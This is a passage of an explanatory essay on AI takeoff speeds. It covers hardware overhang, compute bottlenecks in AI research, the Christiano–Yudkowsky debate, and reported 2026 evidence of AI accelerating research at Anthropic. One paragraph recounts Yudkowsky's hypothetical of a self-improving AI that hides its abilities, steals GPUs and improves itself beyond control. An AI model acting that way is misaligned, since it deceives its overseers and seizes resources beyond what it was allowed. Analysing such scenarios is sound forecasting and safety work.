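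Most of the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested behaved like that, and together gave less than a tenfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023 came from two changes: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had credited the transformer with about a sevenfold gain, or only about 20% of the total on the same kind of scale.

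The larger figures are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude, and the researchers warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. If the pattern holds, though, the date of a discovery matters a great deal. Researchers who had kept using LSTMs until 2023 would have gained a factor of more than 350 by switching, several times the gain from switching in 2017. This is how a hardware overhang would work with chips that are already in use. The actual history was closer to Christiano's picture, because researchers found the transformer early and most of its advantage arrived gradually as they built larger models.

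The same pattern would also make a 50-fold saving on small computers less likely. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) includes a comparison similar to the first of Christiano's chess matches, in which a newer system has to reach an old standard with less computation. Google's Flan-UL2 took about 10^23.1 operations to train, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B reached a similar benchmark score with 10^21.4, a 50-fold saving. But Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model, and the figure leaves out the computation used to train that model, much as a measure of a chess program's computation can leave out what was used to build its endgame library.

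Other researchers have not been able to settle whether software gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates software progress from many models' test scores, assumes that they don't, because there wasn't enough data to check. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that if they do depend on scale, progress might slow sharply once compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the available compute caps the gains from better methods, so AI eventually stops improving if the stock of chips is fixed.

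It also offers a less restrictive explanation. Researchers may have found methods that favour large computers because they expected larger computers every year. If they had a fixed amount of compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The past decade can't show how well that would work, because the leading companies' compute grew throughout it.

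## AI that does AI research: Christiano and Yudkowsky on hardware

Until recently, people found almost all the better methods in AI, and people can only work so fast. An AI doing the research itself might find in weeks what would have taken people years, and use each discovery on chips already running. This is the hardest case for Christiano, because heavy investment doesn't limit how much more an AI could learn to do with those chips.

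### A small step past a threshold

Yudkowsky sketched how this might happen in his 2021 commentary on "Takeoff speeds" (in Yudkowsky and Christiano). Suppose somebody combines the parts of general intelligence in a design that gets much better with more GPUs. A developer can give the program 100 times as many GPUs, whereas nobody can make a human brain 100 times larger, and the program might run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It would then have more brainpower to apply to its own design than its designers had.

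In another version, a company has an AI rebuild itself, likes the result and gives it ten times the GPU time. The next system is much more general. It hides its abilities, steals more GPUs and keeps improving. Yudkowsky calls this kind of runaway improvement "foom". He stressed that his view did not depend on any one of these examples.

Christiano argued that AI that is great at self-improvement will come after AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't work that way, and compared them to a nuclear pile, an early form of reactor. Atoms in the pile split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in each generation divided by the number in the previous one. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons to about 1/22,000 of the original, while a factor of 1.001 increases it about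 22,000-fold.

The comparison also supports Christiano's view, because growth just above the threshold is slow. A thousandfold increase takes about 6,900 generations at a factor of 1.001, 690 at 1.01 and 73 at 1.1. If engineers raise the factor gradually, the first pile that sustains itself grows more slowly than any later one. A threshold therefore causes a sudden takeoff only if generations are very short or if something pushes the system well past it. In Yudkowsky's stories, the extra GPUs do this, but a developer already using every available chip would need a large improvement in methods instead.

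In December 2021, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that anyone could predict such an improvement. He was criticising forecasts that compare computers with the human brain, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010. Moravec was nearly right about the computers, but Yudkowsky argued that the hardware needed for AGI falls as people learn more about how to build it. Predicting when there will be enough hardware therefore requires one graph of knowledge over time and another of the hardware needed at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky said neither was available.

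The size of an overhang depends on the same two graphs. If the hardware requirement halves every year while supply doubles, then a year after the lines cross, developers have four times the hardware they need. If one discovery cuts the requirement a thousandfold, they could have hundreds of times what they need on the day the lines cross.

### How long would it take alone?

Christiano thought people could at least reason about the shape of the missing graph. In the September 2021 discussion, Christiano and colleagues considered how long a given AI system would take to improve itself explosively without human help. He expected this time to fall smoothly, and guessed "something like 'halving each year'" based on the rate of progress in hardware and software.

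Under that assumption, a system that would need two years comes about 13 years before one that would need two hours, and nobody would have to wait for the faster one. When the time needed falls from four years to two, waiting a year for the better system saves two years. When it falls from two years to one, the year saved only makes up for the year spent waiting, and after that the wait is longer than the time it saves. The explosion would therefore begin with a system that needs a year or two.

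Christiano similarly expected AI to overtake human researchers when the two were about equally fast. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling took a year. He compared this to human culture, which overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution. He also thought people and AI working together would probably be faster than AI alone, which would smooth the transition further.

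Yudkowsky did not accept that one number could describe the speed of progress. He asked when the intelligence of early humans had been exactly as fast as evolution. He also thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would not improve itself explosively even if it had a billion times longer to think than the systems of 30 years later. Christiano agreed that GPT-3 would never do it, so the time some systems would need is infinite. Ajeya Cotra suggested that the main disagreement was about what happens when this time becomes finite, with Yudkowsky expecting it to drop straight to something fairly short and Christiano expecting it to start long and shrink. Christiano agreed with this description. He thought people could already build a system that would need a long but finite time, but that nobody would bother because it would be uselessly slow.

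### Adding up the doublings

Christiano also described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In this scenario AI is a perfect substitute for human researchers, and earlier systems have had no effect on the physical economy. While people do the research, AI output doubles every year. Then AI takes over, and the next doublings take six months, three months, and so on:

1 year, 1 year, 1 year, 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...

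The shrinking doubling times add up to one year. If S is their sum, then removing the first term leaves a series half as large, so S = 1/2 + S/2, and S = 1. AI output therefore doubles once in the first six months and twice in the first nine. By almost nine hours before the year ends, it has doubled ten times, which is about a thousandfold increase. Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point, but most of the change would come in the last few weeks. Christiano thought this scenario was unlikely but coherent. He added that it could go even faster if people greatly increased their investment just before the end.

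The sequence holds only if research does not get harder. Twice as much AI output halves the time to the next doubling if that doubling needs no more work than the last one. If each doubling instead needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and a series that starts with six months adds up to two years. If each needs twice as much work, every doubling takes six months, and if each needs more than that, the doublings take longer and longer.

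### What is a doubling of hardware worth?

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the hardware would bring AGI about three months sooner. Christiano asked whether he meant that three months of software progress usually equals a doubling of spending on compute. Christiano said this was not far off, but his own guess was about a year.

These figures have opposite implications for the two kinds of overhang. If a developer suddenly gets ten times as many chips, or 3.3 doublings, the gain is worth ten months of progress by Yudkowsky's figure and more than three years by Christiano's. Idle chips should therefore worry Christiano more. If a developer is instead a year ahead of its rivals in software, it gets as much from its chips as they would from twice as many by Christiano's figure, or 16 times as many by Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also expected software to matter more as AGI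 approached. His worry is therefore mainly about busy chips.

As evidence, Christiano pointed to a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to reach a fixed standard had halved in a little over a year. He expected the compute needed for explosive self-improvement to fall more slowly. The image study supports his figure over Yudkowsky's, but only for a task that AI could already do, so it can't show what happens when a new ability appears.

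### Chimpanzees, elephants and dinosaurs

The two men also disagreed about whether hardware or software explains human intelligence. Christiano thought chimpanzees and humans differ mainly in brain size or the number of neurons. Chimpanzees are exceptionally smart among animals, and brain size had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds. He also extrapolated from the relation between brain size and intelligence among humans, with some allowance for adaptations to culture. This put a chimpanzee about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40, which he thought was about right.

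Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small ones. He thought better algorithms had made larger brains worthwhile. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours, and for large dinosaurs a bigger brain would have been a smaller relative burden. If size alone brought intelligence, he argued, one of those lines should have evolved it first. Cotra replied that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and that intelligence might not have helped dinosaurs much. She asked Yudkowsky for a calculation, but he didn't have one.

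Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it first seemed. Yudkowsky's firmest claim was that the ancestors of humans had better algorithms than dinosaurs did. He thought 95% of that improvement should already have been in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Christiano accepted that he might be counting some algorithmic changes as changes in size, because the two tend to occur together.

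If Yudkowsky's version holds for AI, a large stock of hardware can be of little use until somebody finds software that makes good use of it, as he thinks happened with the elephant. If Christiano's version holds, such discoveries come early, while systems are weak, and a long period of scaling up follows. Both versions fit what little the participants knew about evolution, so the dispute gives only weak evidence about AI.

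### Experiments need chips

An AI researcher has to test a new method to find out whether it works, and tests use compute. If AI labor grows enormously while the stock of chips stays fixed, a shortage of compute for experiments may slow research.

How much this matters depends on whether labor can replace compute. If research output is proportional to the square root of labor × compute, then 100 times the labor with the same compute raises output 10-fold. But if each useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute and the chips are already busy, adding labor hardly raises output.

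Tom Davidson examined the cases in between in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He used a standard formula from economics:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labor, all equal to 1 today. The number ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square-root rule. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, the pace of progress can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, however much research labor there is.

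| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labor | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimates from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. A study of American manufacturing found −0.4, and critics have used it to argue that AI improving its own software would soon reach a limit. Davidson thought this was too pessimistic. Those studies cover small changes in the number of workers, while the AI case involves a change of several orders of magnitude. They also leave out workers who become smarter or think faster. Better methods also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

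Critics can answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs matter, and the compute these need doesn't fall, because the biggest runs use all the compute they can. Davidson replied that the largest runs had grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run far fewer such experiments than ten years earlier, yet software progress had not slowed. This is his best argument, although the number of researchers also grew greatly over that time, which may have hidden the effect of running fewer experiments. He thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10–40% chance that AI software would improve enough to increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

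Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the effect directly in AI companies. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, based on how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. Labor can make up for a shortage of compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from accelerating. The exception is if ideas get easier to find as AI improves, in which case there would be an intelligence explosion even with only human researchers.

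Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so an explosion would be possible. Their second counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its total compute, and gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing. Both models describe the same history, in which compute got cheaper but training runs grew so much that each near-frontier experiment got more expensive.

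The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. If the ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

### Estimates of an explosion on fixed chips

In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published an earlier, broader model of takeoff by Davidson, which includes growth in chips and spending as well as software. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. With his best-guess inputs, crossing that gap took about 12 years if AI did none of the work and about five if it helped.

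In most of the simulations where takeoff lasted less than a year, the gap was small and the largest training run used only a small share of the world's chips. Developers could then cross most of the gap by buying or renting more chips. This is the older kind of hardware overhang, although the chips would probably be doing other work rather than sitting idle.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds both chips and human staff fixed. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to divide the same chips among more tasks. If it becomes more efficient without learning new tasks, the work that only people can do limits overall progress.

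Tadepalli estimated how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates only if both numbers are above one. He estimated 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations.

These figures show how much Christiano's extreme sequence depends on research not getting harder. If efficiency is the limit and researchers never duplicate each other's work, then with a return of 1.07 each doubling takes about 4% less time than the last. If the first doubling took six months, the whole series would take about 11 years with that return and about a year and a half with a return of 2.52. With a return below one, it would never finish.

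Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so it leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* suggests that such a shortage could change the answer. It gives compute two thirds of the weight in research and labor one third, which cuts the returns about threefold, to below one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that a shortage of data could hold back progress.

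### One company's speed-up

By late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

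The figure is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for METR's conclusions.

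Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling research labor. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that growth in training compute also contributes to progress. If better methods normally account for half of it, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumed two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times as much research labor under the square-root rule. She thought the figure might now be about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

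If these estimates are right, compute has limited research less than Whitfill and Wu's second model implies. With ρ at −1, even unlimited labor could at most double the pace of software progress. But Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed, and more compute for experiments could account for some of the gain.

The speed-up also resembles a stage that Christiano described to Yudkowsky in 2021. He expected AI at some point to double the speed of the whole field of AI research, and said the next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three. METR studied one company rather than the whole field, but AI that substantially speeds up human researchers before it can replace them is the intermediate step Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky had allowed for only a short period of such systems, if any.

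The length of this stage is much less clear. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development.
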